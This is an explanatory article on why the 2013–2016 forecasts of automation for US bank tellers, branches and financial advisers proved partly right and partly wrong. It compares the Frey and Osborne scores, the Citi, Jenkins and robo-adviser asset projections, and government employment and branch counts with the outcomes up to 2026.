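# Why Financial Advice and Bank Branches Resisted Predicted Automation

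## What tellers, branches and financial advisers do, and how they are counted

Bank tellers, bank branches and financial advisers provide personal finance services face to face. Tellers are bank employees who handle routine transactions, such as cash withdrawals and cheque deposits, at a branch counter. Households pay financial advisers, listed in US statistics as "personal financial advisors", for advice on investments, retirement, tax and insurance. Between 2013 and 2016, economists, banks and consultants forecast that software would soon displace much of this work, and they were partly right. US teller jobs fell by about a third between 2016 and 2025, and the branch network shrank by about a fifth. But the number of advisers rose, and robo-advisers (online services that build and maintain a portfolio from a questionnaire) gathered only about a tenth of the assets projected for 2020 in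 the most famous forecast.

How wrong a forecast was depends a good deal on how one defines the work, who pays for it, and which count of workers one uses. The counts differ more than most people would expect.

### Tellers and branches

According to *Tellers*, an entry in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of occupations, bank tellers count the cash in their drawers at the start and end of each shift and must make the amounts balance. During the shift they handle cheques, cash, money orders and foreign currency, take orders for bank cards and answer questions about accounts. Before cashing a cheque, they verify the customer's identity and check that the account holds enough money. They also have a small selling role. If they learn that a customer might want a loan or a savings certificate, they can mention the product and refer the customer to a colleague. Head tellers draw up schedules,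 deal with errors in accounts and look after the vault. Training is short, and median pay was $43,030 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all US workers.

Besides serving customers at the counter, branch staff open accounts, make loans, and sell cards, insurance and investments. A branch on a busy street also advertises the bank. Some financial advisers work in branches too, and banks and other lenders employ about 16 percent of all advisers.

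Few customers pay to see a teller, so banks fund their branches mostly from the spread on deposits, which is the difference between what a bank earns on its customers' money and what it pays them for it. If a customer keeps $10,000 in an account that pays no interest and the bank lends the money at 4 percent, the bank takes in $400 a year before running costs and bad loans. A branch with $60 million of such deposits brings in $2.4 million a year, from which the bank pays rent and wages. Account charges and loan fees add some income.

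The spread moves with interest rates. From the end of 2008 to the end of 2015, the US central bank held its main rate close to zero. Banks could already borrow for almost nothing, so they gained little from deposits that also cost almost nothing. This made branches look less valuable in those years than they would have at higher rates.

### Advisers

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Personal Financial Advisors*, many advisers spend a lot of their time marketing to potential clients, including through seminars, evening classes and networking events. Advisers ask new clients about their goals, work out what the household needs, and draw up a plan for retirement or a child's education. They then recommend investments or, with the client's permission, buy and sell them directly. Many also give tax advice or sell insurance. Most meet each client at least once a year and change the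 plan when the client marries, has children or needs something different. Advisers also emphasize their role in stopping frightened clients from selling everything in a falling market, though the official list of duties omits this.

The median adviser earned $105,070 in May 2025. Tellers' and advisers' pay hardly overlapped, since nine in ten tellers earned less than $49,680 and nine in ten advisers earned more than $50,190.

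The Bureau describes two ways for advisers at investment and planning firms to earn money, a flat fee and a commission on the products they sell. The most common arrangement in the US today is a yearly percentage of assets under management, meaning the market value of the money that a firm invests for its clients. A typical rate is 1 percent, and on a portfolio of $500,000 that comes to

1% × $500,000 = $5,000 a year.

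The firm usually deducts the adviser's fee from the client's account. At 1 percent a year, the fee rises from $5,000 to $6,000 if a $500,000 portfolio grows to $600,000, though the amount of work may be the same. If the portfolio earns 5 percent a year before the fee and 4 percent after it, $500,000 grows in twenty years to about $1.10 million instead of $1.33 million. A software service that charged 0.25 percent would take $1,250 in the first year, which helps explain why forecasters thought human advisers were under threat.

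The same arithmetic explains why advisers prefer wealthier clients. An adviser with a hundred clients who have $500,000 each brings in $500,000 a year. If those clients have $50,000 each, the adviser brings in only $50,000, which is less than half the median adviser's pay, before the firm covers any other costs. Small savers were therefore already badly served, so a cheap service for them might take no business from anyone.

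### What software could do in 2015

Economists define exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could perform or speed up. The table gives a rough judgement of what products on sale in the US in 2015 could do for each task.

| Task | Could software do it in 2015? |
|---|---|
| Teller: take in and pay out money | Yes. Cash machines did both, and a phone could photograph a cheque for deposit |
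| Teller: check identity | Yes for a customer with a card and PIN or a password; doubtful cases went to staff |
| Teller: answer questions and refer | Balances and payments, yes; sorting out an error or noticing a need, mostly no |
| Branch: open accounts | Often, online, though some applications still ended in a visit |
| Branch: lend | Credit cards and small personal loans, largely; mortgages and business loans still took staff time |
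| Branch: sell and advertise | Partly, through websites and apps |
| Adviser: find clients | Only through advertising |
| Adviser: elicit goals | Through a fixed questionnaire |
| Adviser: plan | Retirement arithmetic, yes; a divorce or a family business, no |
| Adviser: select investments | Yes, usually with low-cost index funds |
| Adviser: handle tax | Some routine steps, such as selling losing holdings to offset gains |
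| Adviser: keep clients from panicking | Automatic messages at most |

Most of the rows where the answer is no involve conversation, and software in 2015 could not hold much of one. Language models, which can, came later. Even the work at the counter was not fully automated. In 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics still expected cash machines that issue debit cards or detect counterfeit notes to become more common.

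A list like this can mislead because it gives every task the same weight. Choosing investments is the most technical thing an adviser does and was the easiest to automate, but it may not take up most of the adviser's week.

### Four questions that forecasts run together

Forecasters who predict job losses because software can do a task make three further assumptions, usually without stating them: that firms and customers will adopt the software, that the service will get cheaper, and that jobs will fall as a result.

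The technical note to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* argues that occupations combine tasks in complicated ways, and that employers and workers can take a long time to fit a new technology into their business even when the technology advances quickly. The mix of tasks in an occupation may also change while demand for the occupation does not. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* similarly notes that people with the same job title in different years may be doing different work. A steady count of advisers could therefore hide a good deal of automation within the job. A better approach is a Census Bureau survey, described in the same report, that asks firms separately whether they use AI and whether that use raises or lowers their headcount.

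Employment in a service is roughly the amount people buy multiplied by the labour each unit takes, so when software reduces that labour, lower prices can preserve jobs by attracting more customers. If software cuts an adviser's hours per client by 20 percent and lower fees bring in 25 percent more clients, employment stays the same, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. This requires fees to fall by the same percentage as hours, and demand elasticity (the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent) to be about one. If fees stay the same, the firm keeps the saving as profit and doesn't gain clients through lower fees.

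Tellers don't fit the scheme well. Their customers already pay nothing at the counter, so cutting the cost of tellers cannot attract more customers through lower prices. A bank could still spend the savings on opening more branches, and the Bureau says the spread of branches drove teller employment in the past. But banks chose to open those branches and could reverse that decision.

Only the last question is about displacement, which happens when a technology reduces the number of people employed in an occupation. A fall in teller numbers alone does not show displacement, because teller numbers could also fall because banks merge or people use less cash.

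### Counting the workers

The US government counts occupations in two quite different ways. In one it asks employers. In the other it asks households.

The employer survey behind the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) draws on a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces. It leaves out the self-employed and the partners of unincorporated firms, which matters for advisers because many run their own practices. It is also slow to reflect change because its estimates pool several rounds of answers. Those for May 2025 combine six rounds going back to November 2022, and the Bureau warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the survey that this pooling limits the survey's usefulness for tracking trends.

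The official ten-year projections start from the employer survey and add self-employed workers from the household survey, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections Data Overview*. The household survey relies on what people report about their own work. According to the Bureau, it defines employment differently from the employer-based counts and includes the self-employed. The household survey's 2025 employment figures are the labour force in each occupation minus the unemployed, calculated from the Bureau's *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*.

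| US count for 2025 | Self-employed? | Advisers | Tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer survey (May) | Left out | 266,800 | 329,480 |
| Official projections, base year | Included | 299,400 | 339,200 |
| Household survey | Included | about 576,000 | about 224,000 |

The United States still has more tellers than financial advisers in data from employers, but data from households show more than two and a half advisers for every teller.

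Self-employment explains only part of the gap in advisers between the household and employer surveys. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series in the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, covers only full-time employees in the household survey and excludes the self-employed, yet it has 444,000 advisers in 2025, about 177,000 more than the employer survey. Job titles probably account for much of the rest. The definition in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* excludes people who sell securities and financial services, who have their own category. Someone whose employer reports them as a sales agent may well tell an interviewer that they are a financial adviser. The shortfall in tellers could have a similar cause if branch staff who spend part of the day at the counter describe themselves as bankers, but that is a guess.

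The sources differ on trends as well as levels. Data USA's *Personal financial advisors*, which republishes figures from another household survey run by the Census Bureau, lists 307,932 advisers in 2014 and 433,079 in 2024, a rise of 41 percent. The site labels this "average annual growth", but it is the total for the decade, or about 3.5 percent a year. Over the same ten years, the full-time series from FRED rose by 19 percent, from 335,000 to 400,000. That series did not grow between 2016 and 2024, but it rose by 11 percent between 2016 and 2025. Jumps of this size look more like sampling noise than hiring. The broader household count also shows moderate growth, from 513,000 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* for 2016 to about 576,000 in 2025. This comparison is slightly inexact because, as the Bureau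 cautions, the 2025 figures average only eleven months, after a government shutdown stopped data collection in October.

The projections have changed more abruptly. O*NET's *National Employment Trends*, a page from the government's occupational database, gives the earlier projection, in which the number of advisers grows 10 percent, from 326,000 in 2024 to 357,200 in 2034. The next projection starts from 299,400 in 2025 and adds only 1 percent by 2035. Its starting count is about 27,000 lower than the 2024 figure, although the FRED series rose by 44,000 over the same year. It seems unwise to draw conclusions from either change. It is fairly safe to say that the number of advisers rose over the decade, but any precise percentage needs the name of its series attached. Comparing a household figure for 2024 with a projections figure for 2025, for example, could show a collapse that never happened.

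### Counting the branches

Branches are easier to count. Every federally insured bank reports its offices as of 30 June each year to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC broadly defines a branch as a place where customers can open accounts, make deposits and borrow. A drive-through facility can qualify, but a cash machine on its own or an office that only makes loans does not. Some published totals include each bank's main office, which adds several thousand to the count.

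Dividing teller employment by the FDIC's branch count overstates the number of tellers per bank branch, because the employment figures include credit union tellers while the FDIC count leaves out credit union offices, which have a different insurer. The count also does not reflect size, so a branch that gives up half its floor space and all but one of its tellers is still counted as one branch.

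## What was forecast between 2013 and 2016

Few forecasts made between 2013 and 2016 were about the numbers of tellers, branches and advisers that the government counts. The most cited one scored occupations by how easily computers could do the work, and it set no firm date. A former chief executive of Barclays and a team of analysts at Citi forecast total bank staff, of whom tellers are only a part. Consultants forecast how much money robo-advisers would manage, which is a poor guide to how many human advisers would lose their clients. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected teller and adviser jobs, but its method assumed no technological surprises.

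### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne of the University of Oxford gave each of 702 US occupations a "probability of computerisation", the probability that computer-controlled equipment could do the job. They collected expert judgements on a few jobs and used a statistical model to extend them to the rest.

Frey and Osborne began by labelling 70 occupations by hand. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read the task lists and job descriptions in O*NET and asked whether the best existing equipment could do each job, given enough data. A job got a 1 if the group thought computers could take over every task, and a 0 otherwise. They chose the 70 jobs they felt surest about. Cashiers, credit analysts and loan officers got a 1, while childcare workers, head cooks and waiters got a 0. Tellers and financial advisers were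 not among the 70, so their scores come entirely from the model.

The model described each job by nine O*NET ratings, which Frey and Osborne chose to reflect human abilities they expected to stay hard to automate for another decade or two. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and handling; originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creativity; and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence. O*NET illustrates such ratings with examples, and on its manual dexterity scale screwing in a light bulb is low and open-heart surgery is high.

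A Gaussian process classifier then estimated the probability that an unlabelled job deserved a 1. This kind of model assumes that jobs with similar ratings have similar hidden scores, *f*, and infers the scores from the labels. It turns a score into a probability with the formula

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)),

so a job with f = 0 gets 0.5, a job with f = 0.32 gets 0.58, and a job with f = 3.9 gets 0.98. Unlike a simple regression, the model lets one rating matter only when another is high.

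Frey and Osborne estimated the probability of automation at 0.98 for tellers and 0.58 for financial advisers. Advisers ranked 324th and tellers 683rd on their list of occupations from least to most automatable. The study classed occupations above 0.7 as high risk, a group that included tellers and accounted for 47 percent of US employment. Advisers fell in the medium-risk group, between 0.3 and 0.7.

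The adviser score of 0.58 is harder to interpret. The model's scores tend towards 0.5 for jobs that resemble none of the 70, so 0.58 could mean that the job has a mixed profile or that the model had little relevant data. Similar occupations also scored very differently. Financial analysts got 0.23, while insurance sales agents got 0.92, even though many advisers also sell insurance.

Frey and Osborne tested the model by fitting it to half of the labelled jobs and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is a good result, but it measures agreement with the researchers' own opinions, since nobody could yet know which jobs computers would take over. Some of the model's results also differed from those opinions. The researchers had labelled waiters as not automatable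 and surveyors as automatable, but the final probabilities of automation were 0.94 for waiters and 0.38 for surveyors. Frey and Osborne considered the model's ability to correct mistaken labels a strength, though the change for waiters doesn't look like a correction.

### Why 0.98 is not a forecast of job losses

Taken at face value, a score of 0.98 means that about 98 of every hundred occupations with that score would turn out to be fully automatable at some point. It does not mean that 98 percent of tellers will lose their jobs, or that computers can do 98 percent of a teller's tasks. The paper gives only a loose timescale, "perhaps a decade or two", and a bank could keep all its tellers for twenty years without contradicting the score.

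Frey and Osborne wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, and they listed what they had left out. They ignored wages and the price of equipment, although firms have less reason to buy a machine where labour is cheap. They made no predictions about regulation or political resistance. They also left out cases where computers take over some tasks and workers spend the time on others, which is probably the most important omission for advisers. Because they studied the mix of jobs that existed in 2010, their results could not include new kinds of work. Of the four questions that forecasts treat as one, they addressed only whether software could do the work, and did not cover adoption, prices or employment.

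The paper's wording partly explains why some readers mistook the 47 percent for a forecast of unemployment. The paper calls the jobs "at risk", treats the probabilities as a rough timeline, and describes high-scoring occupations as "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

### Forecasts of bank staff and branches

Barclays dismissed Antony Jenkins as chief executive in July 2015. That November, in a speech called "Approaching the Uber moment in financial services", he predicted that the number of branches and people employed in the sector might fall by as much as 50 percent over ten years, and by at least 20 percent in a milder scenario. The headline of East & Partners' *Banks will half staff number in next decade* (2015) gave only the upper figure.

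Jenkins spoke of the whole financial services sector, which is much wider than high-street banking, and the quoted forecast named no country. The journalist Steve Slater calculated that it would mean Barclays losing between 26,000 and 66,000 jobs worldwide and between 280 and 700 branches in Britain. The range is so wide that the forecast would be correct whether a bank closed a fifth of its branches or half of them.

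According to Business Insider's *Ex-Barclays boss*, he expected large banks to adopt new technology more slowly than start-ups in lending, payments and wealth management, which would hurt the banks' returns and lead shareholders to push them to automate. He also thought high barriers to entry would let existing banks last longer than the incumbents in many other industries.

Four months later, analysts at the US bank Citi gave more exact figures. In *Digital Disruption*, Ghose, Tian and colleagues (2016) forecast that US bank staff would fall 30 percent, from 2.57 million in 2015 to about 1.8 million in 2025, and that European bank staff would fall 38 percent, from 2.89 million to about 1.8 million. The US figures cover the government category "credit intermediation and related activities", which also includes credit unions and mortgage lenders. The analysts gave no separate total for tellers,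 but they noted that teller numbers had fallen 15 percent since 2007, about two percentage points a year, and expected the decline to speed up.

Ghose and colleagues wrote that bank staff numbers had been falling by about 2 percent a year and that automating retail banking would raise the rate to 3 percent. The 3 percent figure is rough, since a 30 percent fall over ten years works out at 3.5 percent a year and the European figures imply 4.6 percent. The bigger problem is that the trend was mostly European. The analysts themselves reported that most of the US decline happened between 2006 and 2009 and that staff numbers had been fairly stable since. The US forecast therefore required a steady fall to begin after several years of little change.

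Ghose and colleagues expected branch closures mainly because large Nordic banks had already halved their branch numbers from the peak of 2008 and 2009. They put US banks about five years behind European ones, and European banks about a decade behind the Nordic ones. They estimated that branches and their staff made up about 65 percent of a large retail bank's costs, and that a similar share of the staff did processing work that software could eventually take over. They thought banks in developed countries could cut branches by another 30 to 50 percent from 2013 levels.

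Even then, it was doubtful that the US was on the Nordic path. Between 2004 and 2014, the number of branches per 100,000 adults fell from 25.0 to 17.4 in the Nordic countries, but only from 32.5 to 32.4 in the US. Ghose and colleagues reported that branch numbers had grown by 2 to 17 percent over five years in each of the twenty largest US city economies, and that two-thirds of Americans still opened their current accounts in person. They explained the city branches as a way to win deposits where the money is, which is also a reason why a US bank might not want to copy a Norwegian one.

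Ghose and colleagues also described their staff forecast as not far from Jenkins's, because it implied a fall of 40 to 45 percent. But they measured that fall from the peak before the financial crisis, whereas Jenkins was talking about the next ten years. Measured from the same starting point as his, their forecast of a 30 percent fall in the US is in the lower half of his range.

The press reported the forecast somewhat less cautiously. Ghose and colleagues wrote that there "could be" another 30 percent reduction. Mount (2016) wrote in *Your Neighborhood Bank Is About to Have Its 'Uber Moment'* that US bank staffing "will dive 30%", and presented the European figure, which covered all bank employees, as a forecast for branch employment.

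### From a survey to $2.2 trillion

The best-known robo-adviser forecast came from the management consultancy A.T. Kearney in June 2015. The firm expected the assets managed by robo-advisers to grow by 68 percent a year and reach about $2.2 trillion in five years (Regan, 2015, *Ai investment "advisors" to manage over $2 Trillion by 2020*).

The forecast began with a survey of 4,000 American consumers with money to invest. A.T. Kearney told them that a robo-adviser was a low-cost online service that would ask for their risk profile, offer personalised portfolios and rebalance the one they chose, without their having to talk to a live person. Then it asked how likely they were to use one. According to InvestmentNews' *Most investors likely to use robo-advice* (2015), the answers were:

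| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Extremely likely | 4% |
| Very likely | 10% |
| Likely | 19% |
| Somewhat likely | 36% |
| Not at all likely | 31% |

The headline's "most investors" is accurate only if it includes people who were just somewhat likely. Without them the share is 33 percent, and the two strongest answers together come to 14 percent. Only one respondent in five had heard of robo-advisers before, so most were reacting to a description they had just read. An answer of "likely" also doesn't show how much money someone would invest. Someone who tries a service with $2,000 counts the same in the survey as someone who moves a $500,000 retirement fund, though the second adds 250 times as much to assets under management.

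A.T. Kearney used what Euromoney's *Fintech* labels a "simulation model" to convert intentions into dollars. The firm put robo-advisers' share of US investable assets at 0.5 percent in 2015, 2.7 percent in 2018 and 5.6 percent in 2020. Any such model requires assumptions about how many interested people will open an account and how much they will put in it. As a check on plausibility, the firm pointed to exchange-traded funds, low-cost funds that trade like shares, which grew from 0.2 percent of investable assets in 1999 to 4.9 percent in 2013. A.T. Kearney expected robo-advisers to make a slightly larger gain in five years than these funds had made in fourteen, because it believed information now travelled faster.

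The 68 percent follows from those shares. A rise from 0.5 to 5.6 percent is a factor of 11.2, or about 62 percent a year for five years. If total investable assets also grow by between 3 and 4 percent a year, robo-advisers' assets grow by about 68 percent. The same figures reveal the starting point:

$2.2 trillion ÷ 1.68⁵ ≈ $164 billion.

A.T. Kearney's starting figure for 2015 was almost nine times the estimate from Cerulli Associates, a research firm that covers asset managers. Cerulli put the US market that year at $18.7 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *2,500% asset growth projected for robo-advice platforms* (2015). A.T. Kearney may have counted more services, or it may have relied on the survey, in which 3 percent of banked customers said they already used one. Growth of 68 percent a year from Cerulli's figure would have produced about $250 billion in 2020. That is close to the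 actual total, which The Globe and Mail's *Waiting for the robo-revolution* (2020) put at just over a tenth of the $2.2 trillion A.T. Kearney had forecast. If the totals cover roughly the same services, A.T. Kearney's growth rate was reasonable and most of its error came from its starting figure.

### The other robo-adviser forecasts

In November 2015, Cerulli forecast $489 billion by 2020, with growth coming mainly from large firms that already sold investments directly to the public. Revesz (2015), in *Cerulli*, named Vanguard's Personal Advisor among the services leading the trend. That service combines software with a human adviser, so the description A.T. Kearney gave its respondents would have excluded it.

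*The Algorithm Who Advised Me* (Wessel, 2015) reports that another research firm, MyPrivateBanking, estimated global robo-adviser assets at $14 billion at the end of 2014, 83 percent of them in the US, and thought they could reach $255 billion within five years. Its figures excluded money that people invested on a robo-adviser's recommendation but that remained under someone else's control.

Ghose and colleagues drew up US scenarios that looked further ahead, to 2025. They started from $14 billion and multiplied it by 1.5, 1.75 or 2 every year for ten years. A fourth, "blended" scenario came to $3.4 trillion, which matches five years of doubling and five years of 50 percent growth ($14 billion × 2⁵ × 1.5⁵ = $3,402 billion).

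| Forecaster | Region | Starting assets | Forecast | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.T. Kearney, June 2015 | US | $164 billion (implied) | $2.2 trillion in 2020 | 68% |
| Cerulli, November 2015 | US | $18.7 billion | $489 billion in 2020 | 92% |
| MyPrivateBanking, by March 2015 | World | $14 billion | $255 billion within five years | 79% (implied) |
| Citi, March 2016, lowest | US | $14 billion | $0.8 trillion in 2025 | 50% |
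| Citi, blended | US | $14 billion | $3.4 trillion in 2025 | 73% on average |
| Citi, middle | US | $14 billion | $3.8 trillion in 2025 | 75% |
| Citi, highest | US | $14 billion | $14.3 trillion in 2025 | 100% |

A.T. Kearney's forecast total for 2020 was more than four times Cerulli's, although Cerulli assumed faster growth. FinanceFeeds' *Will robo-advisory firms survive sharing the market with big banks?* compared A.T. Kearney's figure with MyPrivateBanking's and called the numbers "wildly different". But people often cited such forecasts together as if they agreed. KPMG (2016), for example, cited both A.T. Kearney and Cerulli in a paper on robo-advice.

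The Citi scenarios apply compound growth at different assumed rates and don't model customer behavior. In the highest scenario, US robo-advisers would have managed nearly half as much money as the $30.4 trillion that all the world's mutual funds held when Ghose and colleagues were writing. The starting figure also looks like a mistake, because it equals MyPrivateBanking's estimate for the whole world, of which the US share was only $11.6 billion. Starting from the US share and doubling every year for ten years would lower the highest scenario by about $2.4 trillion.

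### Whose money would move

Even if the $2.2 trillion forecast had been correct, it would not have shown that advisers were about to lose their jobs. A.T. Kearney expected about half the money to come from existing investments and half from money not yet invested. Wealth Professional, a trade publication for advisers, reported the first half as money taken from traditional advisers. But in the survey, two-thirds of the likely early adopters managed their own investments, some with occasional guidance, and only 17 percent had an adviser or a manager.

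A.T. Kearney forecast that advisers would lose between $8 billion and $12 billion in revenue by 2020, or as much as $90 billion if firms started a price war. Euromoney opened its article with the $90 billion figure. Uday Singh, a partner at A.T. Kearney, thought a price war likely. On jobs, he told Consulting Magazine (2015) that there would be "more anxiety than actual impact" in the short term. He thought robo and human advisers together would be "a winning combination", because some clients would want to talk to a person when markets fell. In the same year, IEEE Computer Society quoted him as seeing "every reason to believe that adoption will be exponential", which is compatible with his view on jobs.

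### The official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also forecast employment for financial advisers and bank tellers. Ghose and colleagues cited its projection that adviser jobs, which had doubled between 2000 and 2010, would grow by 27 percent between 2012 and 2022. In its next round, for 2014 to 2024, the Bureau projected 30 percent growth for advisers and an 8 percent decline for tellers.

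Frey and Osborne explained in a footnote that the Bureau's projections assumed normal technological progress and left out breakthroughs that might be seen as conjecture, while their own paper was about those breakthroughs. The 0.58 score for advisers is therefore compatible with the projected 27 percent growth, because the occupation could grow for ten years and still become automatable later. For tellers, the Bureau and Citi both expected a decline but disagreed about its speed, since a decline faster than two percentage points a year would eliminate more than a fifth of the jobs in a decade.

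### People who doubted the forecasts

Some of the clearest doubts appeared alongside the forecasts. Ghose and colleagues titled their chapter on robo-advisers "Complementary, not Substitutional". They expected the software to make advisers more productive, and thought richer clients would always demand face-to-face meetings. Economists use the term complementarity when automating some tasks makes the remaining human work more valuable or more in demand. Elsewhere in the report, Jonathan Larsen, who ran Citi's retail and mortgage business, recalled confident predictions from fifteen years earlier that bank branches would disappear, but he still expected some US banks to close more than half of their branches within five years. He also said new robo-advisers were struggling to find customers because brand and trust take time to build.

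Others doubted that robo-advisers and human advisers were competing for the same clients. Laura Varas of the research firm Hearts & Wallets, whom Regan quoted, saw little threat to traditional advisers because most of them had "happily ignored" younger investors. Howard Kramer, a financial adviser in Florida with an obvious interest in the question, told InvestmentNews that the new services offered "robo management" rather than advice, since advice meant listening to what was going on in someone's life.

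Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) found the experts it surveyed evenly split over how the technology would affect overall employment by 2025, although nearly all of them expected it to advance greatly. The most common argument among those who were not worried was that technology had historically created as many jobs as it displaced, and they saw no reason for that to change. This argument is about the total number of jobs, so it does not rule out losses in particular occupations, such as bank tellers.

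## What happened to the jobs, the branches and the assets

Most of the forecasts ran to 2020, 2024 or 2025, and those years have passed. The table sets each one against the outcome.

| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne: 0.98 probability that computers could do a teller's job | US teller jobs fell 32.5% from 2016 to 2025 | Right direction, but no date or number of jobs to score |
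| Frey and Osborne: 0.58 for financial advisers | Adviser jobs rose about 10% over the same years | Too vague to score |
| Official projection: teller jobs down 8%, 2016 to 2026 | Down 32.5% by 2025 | Far too cautious |
| Citi: teller decline faster than two percentage points a year | 3.6 points a year | Right |
| Jenkins: 20% to 50% fewer branches in ten years | US down 19% from 2014 to 2024; Britain down 34% in five years | Just missed in the US, met in Britain |
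| Citi: 30% to 50% fewer branches than in 2013 in developed countries | As above | Wrong for the US, right for Britain |
| Jenkins: 20% to 50% fewer staff in ten years | EU banks down 26% at most | Low end possible |
| Citi: European bank staff down 38%, 2015 to 2025 | Down 26% at most | Too high |
| Citi: US bank staff down 30%, 2015 to 2025 | Tellers and closed branches explain about a third of such a fall | Probably too high |
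| Official projection: adviser jobs up 30%, 2014 to 2024 | Up 20% from 2016 to 2024, but only 10% from 2016 to 2025 | Right direction, probably too high |
| A.T. Kearney: $2.2 trillion with US robo-advisers in 2020 | Roughly $230 billion | Nearly ten times too high |
| A.T. Kearney: advisers lose $8 billion to $12 billion in revenue by 2020 | About $1 billion at most | Far too high |
| Cerulli: $489 billion in 2020 | Roughly $230 billion | About twice too high |
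| MyPrivateBanking: $255 billion worldwide by about 2020 | Roughly $230 billion in the US alone | Close |
| Citi: $0.8 trillion to $14.3 trillion with US robo-advisers in 2025 | In 2020, on the path to $3.8 trillion | Middle scenario right at the halfway mark |

Forecasters erred in both directions rather than simply overrating software. The official projection for tellers was among the most cautious in the table and also among the least accurate, while A.T. Kearney's total for robo-advisers was far too high.

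The word "resisted" fits financial advisers and partly fits US branches, whose number has stopped falling. It does not fit tellers, and it hardly fits British branches.

### Tellers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 502,700 teller jobs in 2016 and projected that the number would fall by 8 percent, or about 40,000, by 2026. By 2025, a year before the projection period ended, only 339,200 were left. The loss of 163,500 jobs was about four times the projected number. Teller employment fell by 4.3 percent a year, compared with the 0.8 percent a year implied by the projection.

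Both totals come from the same official series, so the comparison is fairly reliable. If anything, the 2025 figure is too high, because it is based partly on older answers from employers, who probably had more tellers then.

Ghose and colleagues at Citi made a better forecast. They expected the decline in teller numbers to speed up, and it did, running at 3.6 percentage points a year between 2016 and 2025, up from about two.

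The Bureau now projects that the number of tellers will fall another 13 percent, to 294,500 in 2035. That is 1.4 percent a year, a third of the recent pace. If the number kept falling at 4.3 percent a year, about 219,000 tellers would remain. The Bureau expects fewer tellers because of online banking, more capable cash machines, and video kiosks that let one teller serve several sites. Those reasons don't explain why the decline should slow so much, and the Bureau's last projection also underestimated the decline.

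Few of these losses need to involve dismissals. The Bureau expects about 26,800 teller openings a year as people retire or move to other work. The projected decline averages about 4,500 jobs a year, so banks could manage it by leaving some of those posts empty. If technology is the reason, this is still displacement, but it is less noticeable than a layoff.

### US branches

In *Where's The Bank?* (2025), Federal Reserve Board economists Adams and Sherlund counted 94,725 bank branches in 2014 and 76,742 in 2024, a fall of 19 percent. From the peak of about 99,500 shortly after the financial crisis, the fall was 23 percent.

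Branch losses varied by type of lender. Commercial banks cut 17 percent of their branches. Savings institutions, which are smaller lenders that traditionally concentrated on mortgages, went from about 8,200 branches to 4,700, a fall of 42 percent. Credit unions kept about 20,000 branches throughout. With credit unions included, the total fell by about 16 percent. This is the better figure to compare with teller jobs, because the teller count includes credit unions.

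If teller jobs had fallen only at the same rate as all these offices, about 79,000 would have been lost. The actual loss was 163,500, so about half came from closures and half from employing fewer tellers in the branches that stayed open. This split is rough because the dates don't match exactly. Closed branches were also probably smaller than average, in which case staffing cuts in the remaining branches explain a larger share of the loss. Either way, teller jobs fell proportionally much more than branches did.

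According to a household survey that Adams and Sherlund cite, the share of households that banked mainly through a teller fell from 33.3 percent in 2013 to 15.1 percent in 2023. But 67.9 percent still used a teller at least sometimes in 2023, down from 78.8 percent in 2013. A bank with many occasional visitors and few regular ones has a reason to keep its branches open with fewer staff.

Customers also lost less access to branches than the 19 percent figure suggests. Adams and Sherlund measured the distance from small census areas to the nearest branch and found that the average grew by 0.02 to 0.28 miles between 2014 and 2024, depending on how densely people lived and worked in the area. Banks tended to close branches near other branches. A study they cite found that the median branch closed between 2013 and 2018 was about 0.18 miles from a remaining branch in cities and about 0.64 miles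 in rural areas. However, averages can hide places that lost their only branch, and an extra quarter of a mile matters more to someone without a car.

The number of bank branches fell for about fifteen years. According to the Richmond Fed, closures exceeded openings every year from 2010, and the pandemic pushed closures above 4,000 in 2020. The decline had nearly stopped by 2025. American Banker's *The more things change* (2026) puts that year's net loss at about 400 branches, or roughly half a percent.

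The number of US bank branches then began to rise. NCRC, a US coalition that campaigns for fair lending, tracks openings and closures from the deposit insurer's records. Its *After 15 years of bank closures, new branches are having a resurgence* (2026) reported a net gain of 71 branches in the last quarter of 2025 and 50 in the first quarter of 2026. For the second quarter, NCRC's *Bank branch trends for 2026 (2nd quarter)* (2026) reported 261 openings and 248 closures, a net gain of 13. In August, Place's *Branch openings outpace closings for three straight quarters* (2026) described this as the first sustained rise in 17 years.

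Branch numbers have changed direction, but the rise is very small. The three gains total 134 branches, less than 1 percent of what the country lost between 2014 and 2024, and each was smaller than the one before. NCRC warns that the quarterly figures can shift because banks file some openings and closures late.

NCRC found that openings held roughly steady while closures dropped, and it left open whether banks had changed strategy or had run out of branches that were easy to close. A single bank's closures can still have a large effect on the net change. TD Bank closed 51 branches in the first quarter of 2026, and without those closures the net gain would have been 101 instead of 50. A similar round of closures in the second quarter would have erased that quarter's net gain of 13.

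In the year to mid-2026, the Southeast, the Southwest and the Rocky Mountain states added branches, while the country's other five regions lost them. Florida and Texas accounted for about half of the combined gain in the Southeast and Southwest. Banks were following customers and deposits.

The FDIC reported more than 76,000 insured bank offices in June 2025, and NCRC reported 74,511 early in 2026. The totals come from different datasets, and NCRC's covers only full-service locations, so the gap between them does not measure branch closures. The network was barely shrinking during that period.

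### Britain, the EU and Jenkins's range

British banks closed branches much faster. The consumer association Which? (2026) has counted 6,872 closures by banks and building societies since January 2015, or 69 percent of the network. Closures peaked at 867 in 2017, and banks still close hundreds of branches a year.

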